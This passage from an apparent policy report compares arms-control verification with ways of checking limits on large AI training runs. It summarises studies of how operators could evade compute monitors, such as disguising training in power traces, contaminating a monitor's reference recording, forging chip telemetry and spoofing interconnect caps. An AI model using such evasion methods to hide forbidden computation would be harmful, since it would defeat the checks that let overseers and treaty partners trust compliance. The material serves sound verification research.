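New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it counted the warheads actually on each missile. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads every missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites. The Arms Control Association reported that by February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged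 more than 14,700 notifications.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors |
| SALT I, 1972 | New fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles | Satellites |
| INF, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Inspectors at bases, destruction sites and factory gates |
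| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Full lists every six months and 12 types of inspection |
| New START, 2010 | 700 missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Shared lists and up to 18 inspections a year |

New START was less strict in some ways than the treaty it replaced. American inspectors no longer lived at Votkinsk, and Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, called the new verification system far less effective than the old one and warned that it made rapid breakout possible. Mayhew and colleagues say that the two governments chose a lighter system mainly to save money. The new rules gave each side more information about deployed missiles, but the Americans gave up one source of early warning about missiles on their way to deployment.

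### What was left after February 2026

Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data and inspections in response. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) said it could not certify that Russia was complying.

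Even so, both governments continued to signal that they were keeping to the treaty's numerical limits. In January, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large breaches. Satellites and habit probably help explain this, and each side also had less reason to build quickly while the other seemed to hold back. Uncertainty about smaller breaches grew with each year without inspections.

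In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently did not answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". For the first time in decades, the two largest nuclear arsenals had no legally binding limits.

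Lewis and Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant found no dialogue under way (*How the American "better" became the enemy of the good*, 2026). In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

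On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. This suggests China would be reluctant to accept a ceiling in any AI agreement while it believes it is behind.

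### Why the checks worked

Missiles are large, countable and slow to build. The treaties of the 1980s and 1990s tracked each one from the factory to the base to its destruction, so a state that lied about a missile had to keep its false account consistent at every stage. Mayhew and colleagues add that no verification method was reliable alone. Warheads are small enough to hide, which is one reason the treaties dealt with them through the missiles that carried them, and one reason no treaty has yet used the authentication methods described in the previous section.

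The parties could also tolerate a little cheating, because American officials mainly wanted to catch militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Random checks suit that standard. Suppose 80 missiles left Votkinsk in a year, and the Americans could have opened eight canisters but had no imaging machine. They would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding a single smuggled SS-20, but about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one if there had been ten. One extra missile would hardly have mattered to a country with thousands of warheads.

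An arms agreement can tolerate less undetected cheating as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding 10 per cent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10 per cent of 100, and that even one or two could be decisive if everyone else had none. A limit on AI training may resemble the case where everyone else has none, because a single forbidden run could produce a model that its owner can copy at will. Monitors of the example agreement would then need a much better chance of catching a single violation than the inspectors at Votkinsk needed.

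Private channels for complaints helped too. The dispute over the X-ray machine ended quickly because technical experts could meet and change the procedures. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and their joint commission failed to resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse partly on underuse of the commission, and warn that positions harden once a dispute becomes public. This may be too kind to the parties, since a commission can clear up a misunderstanding but can do little about a missile that one side has decided to keep.

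None of this required the rivals to stop competing. In August 1963, the month the United States signed the test ban, its officials began preparing larger underground tests. While American inspectors measured the railcars, Soviet workers assembled SS-25s that could reach American cities. New START inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but did not resume after it launched its full invasion of Ukraine.

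Danger alone did not bring about strict verification either. Uppsala University (2026) scored treaties by how intensively their parties check them, in an analysis written with AI in mind. Treaties on high-risk subjects scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which merely allowed observation flights, scored 36.47. The study finds that politics explains these exceptions better than risk does.

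### Did they give up anything they wanted?

A sceptic could argue that the superpowers gave up only what they no longer needed. By 1963 they could develop weapons underground, and underground testing increased after the test ban, according to EBSCO's entry on the treaty. New START required few cuts from Russia. In September 2011 Russia had 1,566 deployed warheads, 16 above the coming limit, and 516 deployed missiles and bombers, 184 below it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It could have built more launchers and still complied. The United States had to remove 240 warheads and 122 missiles and bombers.

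The INF Treaty is harder to explain this way. The Soviet Union gave up 654 SS-20s, a modern missile with three warheads, and the United States scrapped Pershing IIs that it had begun deploying only in 1983, despite large protests in Europe. Both sides wanted these weapons when they built them. But they kept long-range missiles, submarines and bombers that could strike many of the same targets. The evidence fits a weaker version of the sceptic's claim, in which rivals will give up something valuable if they have another way to achieve the same purpose.

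A limit can be useful even when states give up little by accepting it. A government that cannot see its rival's forces may build weapons against an imaginary threat, as the false alarm about Soviet missiles showed in the late 1950s. American planners learned from regular counts of Russian launchers that they did not need to prepare for a sudden build-up, whether or not Russia had ever wanted one.

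A sceptic would ask what an AI developer could do instead of a forbidden training run. It might find a more efficient training method, or give an existing model more computing time to work on each problem. If these substitutes work well, Washington and Beijing could sign a cap on large runs without giving up much, and they would shift their competition to work the cap does not cover, as nuclear testing moved underground. If they work poorly, the cap would restrain both countries much more, and each would have a stronger reason to refuse it or to cheat.

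## What inspections missed in biological, chemical and nuclear programmes

The Soviet Union secretly worked on biological weapons for about 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had joined, came into force in March 1975. The convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it provided no inspectors. Satellites that could count missile silos for the arms treaties of that decade could not measure stocks of germs. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

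### A weapons programme inside a drug company

Western governments accepted a treaty without inspectors partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. The United States had given up its own in 1969. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed, and in the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and drugs. It came to employ tens of thousands of people. The wider Soviet weapons programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

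In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. In 1994, scientists who had mapped the Sverdlovsk victims showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

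It is doubtful that routine inspections would have exposed the programme much sooner. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley points out, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. (An earlier section explained why such dual-use technologies are so hard to verify.)

Members of the convention tried to add inspections anyway. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol with declarations, random visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. Daley adds that members had also quarrelled over export controls.

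The American objection was reasonable for routine visits, but inspectors with much wider powers have uncovered a biological programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could search almost anywhere in Iraq, a power few states would grant unless they had just lost a war. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

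Compliance and verification are back on the agenda 25 years after the protocol failed. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), they are among seven subjects before a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left. It had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but members were still arguing about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology.

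### Iraq's secret work beside the declared sites

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons. Under a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, it declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked that none had gone missing. The IAEA is good at this kind of accounting. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under such an agreement.

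After Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium in separate facilities, some of them next to the buildings that inspectors visited. The inspectors were there to check declared material and did not search the neighbouring buildings. The programme was discovered about ten years later, only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 and the Security Council forced it to admit inspectors with new powers. By then, Baker writes, Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a weapon.

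Baker collects several explanations for this gap. The negotiators who drafted the standard agreement around 1970 assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, that few states could carry out the whole process of making bomb material alone, and that no government would let inspectors roam. Iraq proved the first assumption wrong. Baker thinks the other two were reasonable at the time but later stopped being so, and that the agreements were too inflexible to adapt. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under the same kind of agreement. Israel destroyed a building in Syria, and several years later the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

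The IAEA responded with the *Additional Protocol* of 1997, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere, but a state that says it cannot give access may offer a neighbouring location instead.

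Baker found that, even with these powers, the IAEA identifies suspicious sites mainly from tips by national intelligence agencies, and has no independent process for finding hidden plants that is as thorough as its accounting at declared ones. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear work. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements.

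### The weapons Syria did not declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, which the biological treaty lacks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched as member states destroyed their stockpiles. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) reports that by July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. This was a great success, because poison gas had once been an ordinary weapon of war. But inspectors could only watch the destruction of weapons that somebody had declared or found.

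Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin had killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States had threatened to attack. It promised to declare and give up its entire chemical arsenal. In 2014 ships took the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction, and the OPCW later confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared.

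The inspectors doubted Syria's list almost from the start. They raised 26 problems with it, and Syria resolved seven. President Bashar al-Assad's air force used sarin again in 2017. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest of its chemical weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights under the treaty. Just after Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW (2024) told its members that Syria might never have declared large amounts of chemical weapons, and that nobody could confirm what had happened to some of those it had declared.

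Inspectors found the weapons only because the government changed. The new authorities let them travel and handed over dozens of boxes of documents. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 a team visiting some of these other sites found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta, and Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* matched the bombs to the 2017 attacks. In August the OPCW confirmed that 42 bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). At another site, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the OPCW learned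 of them.

Unlike their colleagues in Iraq, the inspectors were right about Syria for more than ten years. They could show that Syria's declaration was inconsistent, but they could not find the missing weapons without the government's help, and no penalty that other states were willing to impose changed Assad's mind.

For such cases, the convention lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member requested one in the treaty's first 24 years, and no request has become public since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site. The host can also take up to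 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the suspected area. That may be long enough to remove evidence, and an inspection that found nothing would help a guilty state.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, but the treaty's members have never practised one against a reluctant host. Under the example agreement, the technical secretariat would request visits. These requests might be easier to make than a formal accusation by one government against another, particularly if the secretariat made them often over small discrepancies.

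### Iran's year of warning

Iran also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed a second one inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran maintained that its programme was peaceful. In 2015 it agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions.

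Inspectors could then follow Iran's uranium from the mill onwards. They also monitored workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have had trouble equipping a secret plant. Instruments at Natanz continuously measured the level of enrichment. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If it refused access to a suspected site, a commission of eight members could settle the matter by five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even by voting together. The whole process could take no more than 24 days.

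The negotiators wanted any attempt to make a bomb to take long enough for others to respond. They focused on *breakout time*, how long Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion, as its benchmark for that amount. Producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges. If each did 0.9 units a year, together they would do about 4,550 units a year and need 14 months. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium, which had already taken about 950 units of work to make. Using it would have cut the time to just under 12 months.

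This rough calculation is close to the American government's target of one year, compared with an estimated two or three months before the agreement. It leaves out the time needed to turn the uranium into a working bomb and the possibility that Iran would reinstall the thousands of machines it had put in storage.

The United States withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The IAEA could still use its powers under the Additional Protocol. Acting partly on tips from other states, inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites and found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain, a discovery Baker credits to those powers. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes more than 95 per cent of the work needed for weapon-grade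 uranium. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The breakout time had fallen to a week or two.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States later joined the bombing. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

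The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but as of November Iran had not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), but he cannot enforce it.

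Supporters of the strikes can argue that inspectors had watched Iran come within weeks of having enough uranium for a bomb and could not stop it. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich more, but they also left governments knowing less about the uranium Iran already had than they knew on 12 June 2025. A state that bombed a rival's data centre would probably have the same problem, because the rival would expel any inspectors and the attacker might never learn whether a copy of the model had survived.

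### How AI compares

The table compares these activities and three parts of AI development on four features that helped or hindered inspectors. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a finished model.

| Activity | Visible from outside? | Separable from civilian work? | Slow to complete? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Barely | No | No | No |
| Iraqi enrichment before 1991 | Partly | Partly | Yes, years | Hardly |
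| Syria's undeclared munitions | No | Yes | No, they already existed | Yes, but nobody asked |
| Iranian enrichment under the 2015 agreement | Yes, with instruments inside | Yes, by enrichment level | Yes, about a year | Yes, within 24 days |
| Large AI training runs | Partly | Poorly | Fairly, weeks or months | Only if states agree to it |
| Stored model weights | No | No | No, copying is quick | Only if states agree, and of little use |
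| Research ideas | No | No | It varies | Hardly |

Large training runs are most like uranium enrichment. Both take time and need a big industrial plant with a lot of specialised equipment, and the same plant can do permitted or forbidden work. But checking what a cluster of chips is computing is harder than checking how enriched uranium is, which an instrument in a pipe can measure. A training run also takes weeks or months instead of a year. The 24 days that Iran could have spent disputing a visit would be far too long if the run could finish first.

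Stored model weights are harder to find than Syria's bombs because they fit on a few drives and look like any other encrypted data. They are also easy to replace. When the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, it knew Syria had 42 fewer, but inspectors who deleted a forbidden model could not know how many copies remained. Scientists can also carry research ideas in their heads, so if the world learns of a secret AI method, it will probably be from a defector like Pasechnik.

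On these features, the best time to catch a forbidden model is during training. (A later section covers how monitors might look for training at hidden sites.)

### The cases that nobody knows about

The historical record may make verification look more effective than it is. States mostly sign demanding agreements when they expect to be able to check compliance, so treaties with inspectors, such as the missile treaties, tend to cover the easier problems. A ban on germ weapons was too hard to verify, so there are no biological inspections from which to calculate a success rate.

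Cheating that was never discovered is also missing from the record. Suppose ten states run secret programmes. Inspectors find five, defectors or wars expose two more, and three are never discovered. A historian would credit the inspectors with finding five of seven programmes, or 71 per cent, when they had found only half. Iraq's programme came to light after a military defeat, the Soviet one through a defector and a new president, and the Syrian munitions after a revolution. Without those events, all three states might still appear compliant, although inspectors would still be raising concerns about Syria.

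Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI. A government with a secret model for breaking into foreign networks would gain most by using it quietly, and would not need a test explosion that others could detect.

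The record also understates how often verification works, because it cannot show when fear of inspectors deterred a state from cheating. Nor does one failure prove that a later system would fail in the same way. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while it was applying the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but the protocol has hardly been tested, because Iran was the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it.

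### Baker's early assessment

In an April 2023 study, Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, examined whether nuclear verification offered a usable precedent for AI. He compared non-proliferation treaties, American and Russian missile treaties, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations.

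He was cautiously hopeful about AI agreements covering large training runs on specialised chips. He argued that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. States already disclose the locations of nuclear plants and missile bases, so they might disclose data centres. By his rough calculation, inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. But engineers would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips had done without exposing private data. Governments would also need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could expand, much as the IAEA had started with research reactors and the superpowers had inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

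Later work has kept much of this argument but changed the plan. Baker relied on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log. His 2025 study with Gabriel Kulp and others added separate monitoring devices and checks that rely on people, including whistleblowers, so that one broken mechanism would not defeat the whole system. Shih and colleagues also combine several approaches, and they expect that more capable AI may require more ambitious methods. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify a compute threshold, so the preparations Baker had called for two years earlier were still incomplete.

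Daley thinks nuclear arms control offers useful methods for AI, but doubts that rival states would have the same motives to reach an agreement. He points out that some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, while an AI race might give one side a lasting monopoly.

Events in Iran since Baker wrote have also complicated the precedent. His study measured how well inspectors detect violations while they have access, and by that standard the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement did well. But the United States left it less than three years after signing, while Iran was still complying.

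## Can limits on large-scale AI computing be verified?

Computations "do not leave physical traces", as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) note in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. An inspector who visits a data centre the day after a training run cannot tell by looking at the chips that the run took place. A verifier therefore needs measurements or records made while the chips are working, and some reason to believe them.

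Chips are still easier to monitor than anything else that goes into a model, because the largest training runs need so many of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the computation needed to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 58,000 American homes, so a rival can find the site by satellite, though the images don't show what the chips are computing.

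### How long a forbidden run takes

Suppose the threshold in the example agreement is 10²⁶ operations. The United States required developers to report runs above that size from October 2023 until January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does 4 × 10¹⁴. Ten thousand such chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach the threshold.

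Newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with the same 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers.

| Chips used | H100, 16-bit | B200, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 129 days | 64 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 13 days | 6 days |

Monthly inspections could miss a 13-day run. MIRI's draft treaty sets a much lower ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 B200 chips would exceed in about 31 hours.

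A large site can also hide a forbidden run among its ordinary work. In a year, 100,000 B200s can do about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 28 runs at the threshold, so one such run would use only 3.5 per cent of the site's capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes *compute accounting*, in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips do and the verifier checks it. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At a site of this size, the register would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the year's capacity, including the hours when chips were idle or broken.

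### Counting the chips

Compute accounting starts with knowing how many chips there are. States would declare the chips they own and where they keep them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Monitors at the factories would add each new chip to a register. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres, because developers can link several modest sites to train one model. They think even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

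Inspections of this kind need no new technology and could begin almost at once. They assume that the first declaration is complete and that nobody diverts chips on the way from the factory. (The next section covers chips that escape the count.)

A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it messages, and the chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can't make the signal travel faster, but one who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* of the report warns that current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

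Even a perfect register of chips shows only how much computing power a state has, not whether the state is training models or running finished ones, because the same chip can do both. MIRI therefore suggests designing chips that can run models but cannot train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for running models, but a determined state might still train models on them.

### Telling training from other work

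A finished model answers a question by passing it through its layers of calculations. Training adds two more stages, in which the computer works backwards to find how each parameter should change and then updates the parameters. These stages use a chip's processor and memory differently, which affects how much electricity the chip draws.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training from readings that chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, and their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the program in response. Against the most difficult disguises, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The method also assumes that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls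 the machine could forge them or replay old ones.

A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their program used these to distinguish training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not seen. The clearest sign was a brief dip in power during the update stage of training.

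They also tested four disguises, each against a program that had learned from the other three. The program caught training at least 99 per cent of the time under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise updates only a small part of the model and mixes these updates with ordinary questions. The program caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule that checks for the dip. All the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If large runs slowed as much, a 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, giving monitors more time to notice it.

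Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach in November, using a monitor that learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The verifier therefore does not have to predict how an operator will cheat. Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary work on one H200 GPU. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Scher and Thiergart had expected that classifying a state's computing from its power use would be difficult, but thought it might work if verifiers could first record examples on the state's own chips. Kimpson's result supports their view, although he used a tiny model and did not test cheating that adapts to the monitor.

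He also found that an operator could defeat the monitor without anyone noticing, by secretly running training while the verifier records the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 he used to set the alarm level, the monitor detected none of the training that ran alongside permitted work. It raised no extra false alarms and still caught undisguised training more than 99 per cent of the time, so an inspector would have had no reason to suspect a fault, and a simple test would not have revealed one. As with the template in warhead verification, the reference recording must be genuine, so inspectors would have to watch the operator make it.

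False alarms are a bigger problem on a large site. At Kimpson's rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors could ignore isolated alarms, since a big training run should set off thousands at once, but none of these three studies tested this at scale, because none used more than eight chips together.

### Slowing the traffic between chips

A verifier could also try to make large training runs impractical by capping the traffic between groups of chips. Groups that are training one model have to keep exchanging updates, whereas copies of a finished model can answer questions without contacting one another, so the cap would slow training much more than ordinary use.

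Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two computers, each containing two Nvidia A100 chips. Training sent about a gigabyte a second, and answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. Generating images was the most demanding permitted task, peaking at around 700 kilobytes. They concluded that a cap of one megabyte a second would allow all the permitted work they tested and keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

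Under the cap, sending one full set of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 would take more than 15 days, while a training step normally takes about 10 seconds. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, the updates take up 1.34 terabytes. Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin exchanged them only once every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, although the bursts were still easy to spot. For a model of R1's size, 500 steps would take about 83 minutes, and the transfer that followed would still take more than 15 days. But if a developer could compress the updates a hundredfold, the transfer would take less than four hours, and the whole run would take only about four times as long as it would without the cap.

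Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software ran on the computers it was monitoring. It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss brief bursts. Loading an approved model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for this.

They also doubt that a cap would stop reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from how well they score. Producing the answers looks like ordinary use, and only a small part of the work looks like training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training a model and running it may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because developers increasingly improve results by giving finished models more computing time. States might have to rewrite a treaty that covers only training around the time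 its monitoring equipment becomes reliable.

### Signed statements from the chips

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is or what it has run. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. Before a job starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and the model, then signs it with the key. The verifier checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the declared job. This can let the verifier confirm that an approved program is running without seeing the model.

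Some versions of these features are already common, because companies want them for their own security. But a rival government would have to trust that nobody has extracted the key and that the manufacturer left no secret way in. Chinese and American officials would have little reason to believe this about each other's chips. The UN board thinks the confidential-computing features in recent chips are unlikely to withstand every attack a state could make.

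Ammann helped design an alternative called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). It would put a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. This processor would check what goes into and out of the chip, and could block a forbidden run instead of just reporting it. A quorum of the parties could update the rules. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the overall framework as being at an early design stage.

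Cryptographic proofs that a computation took place, described earlier, would reduce the need to trust the chip. These proofs require a lot of computation, so in 2025 Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expected them to have only fairly narrow uses in AI unless researchers made a breakthrough.

Attestation and these proofs also assume that nobody can break the mathematics behind them. Monitoring equipment may stay in a data centre for years, so the parties would need to agree in advance how to replace a signature scheme that becomes unsafe.

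### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can check their output instead. A *network tap* copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design using passive optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre to a recorder. The design needs no processor that both sides trust, and a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can put taps on the links inside a data centre or on those to the outside world, and can add them to existing sites.

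Suppose a Chinese company declares that a cluster is only answering customers' questions. The taps store fingerprints of all the traffic, so the company cannot change its records later. The verifier picks some moments at random. For each one, the company supplies the question, the program and the model, and a separate computer repeats the work. If the result does not match the recorded traffic, the cluster was not doing what the company declared.

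The verifier needs to repeat only a small sample of the recorded work. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre is. If a cheat falsifies only one record in 10,000, the same chance of detection takes about ten times as many checks, but the cheat also gets much less forbidden work done.

Even when no one is cheating, two chips running the same model may give different answers, because they can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *DiFR* (2025) offers two ways to tell these small differences from cheating. The checker can use the same random numbers as the original computer, so that both should nearly always choose the same words, or it can compare compressed versions of the model's internal calculations. Checking an answer can also be three to five times faster than producing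 it, because the model has to write the answer one piece at a time, while the checker already has all of it.

This works only if every cable has a tap and the operator cannot store forbidden work inside the machines between checks. To meet the second condition, a verifier could order the operator to wipe the machines' memory and prove it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of one method. The machine must fill its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so a machine that still holds other data there will fail.

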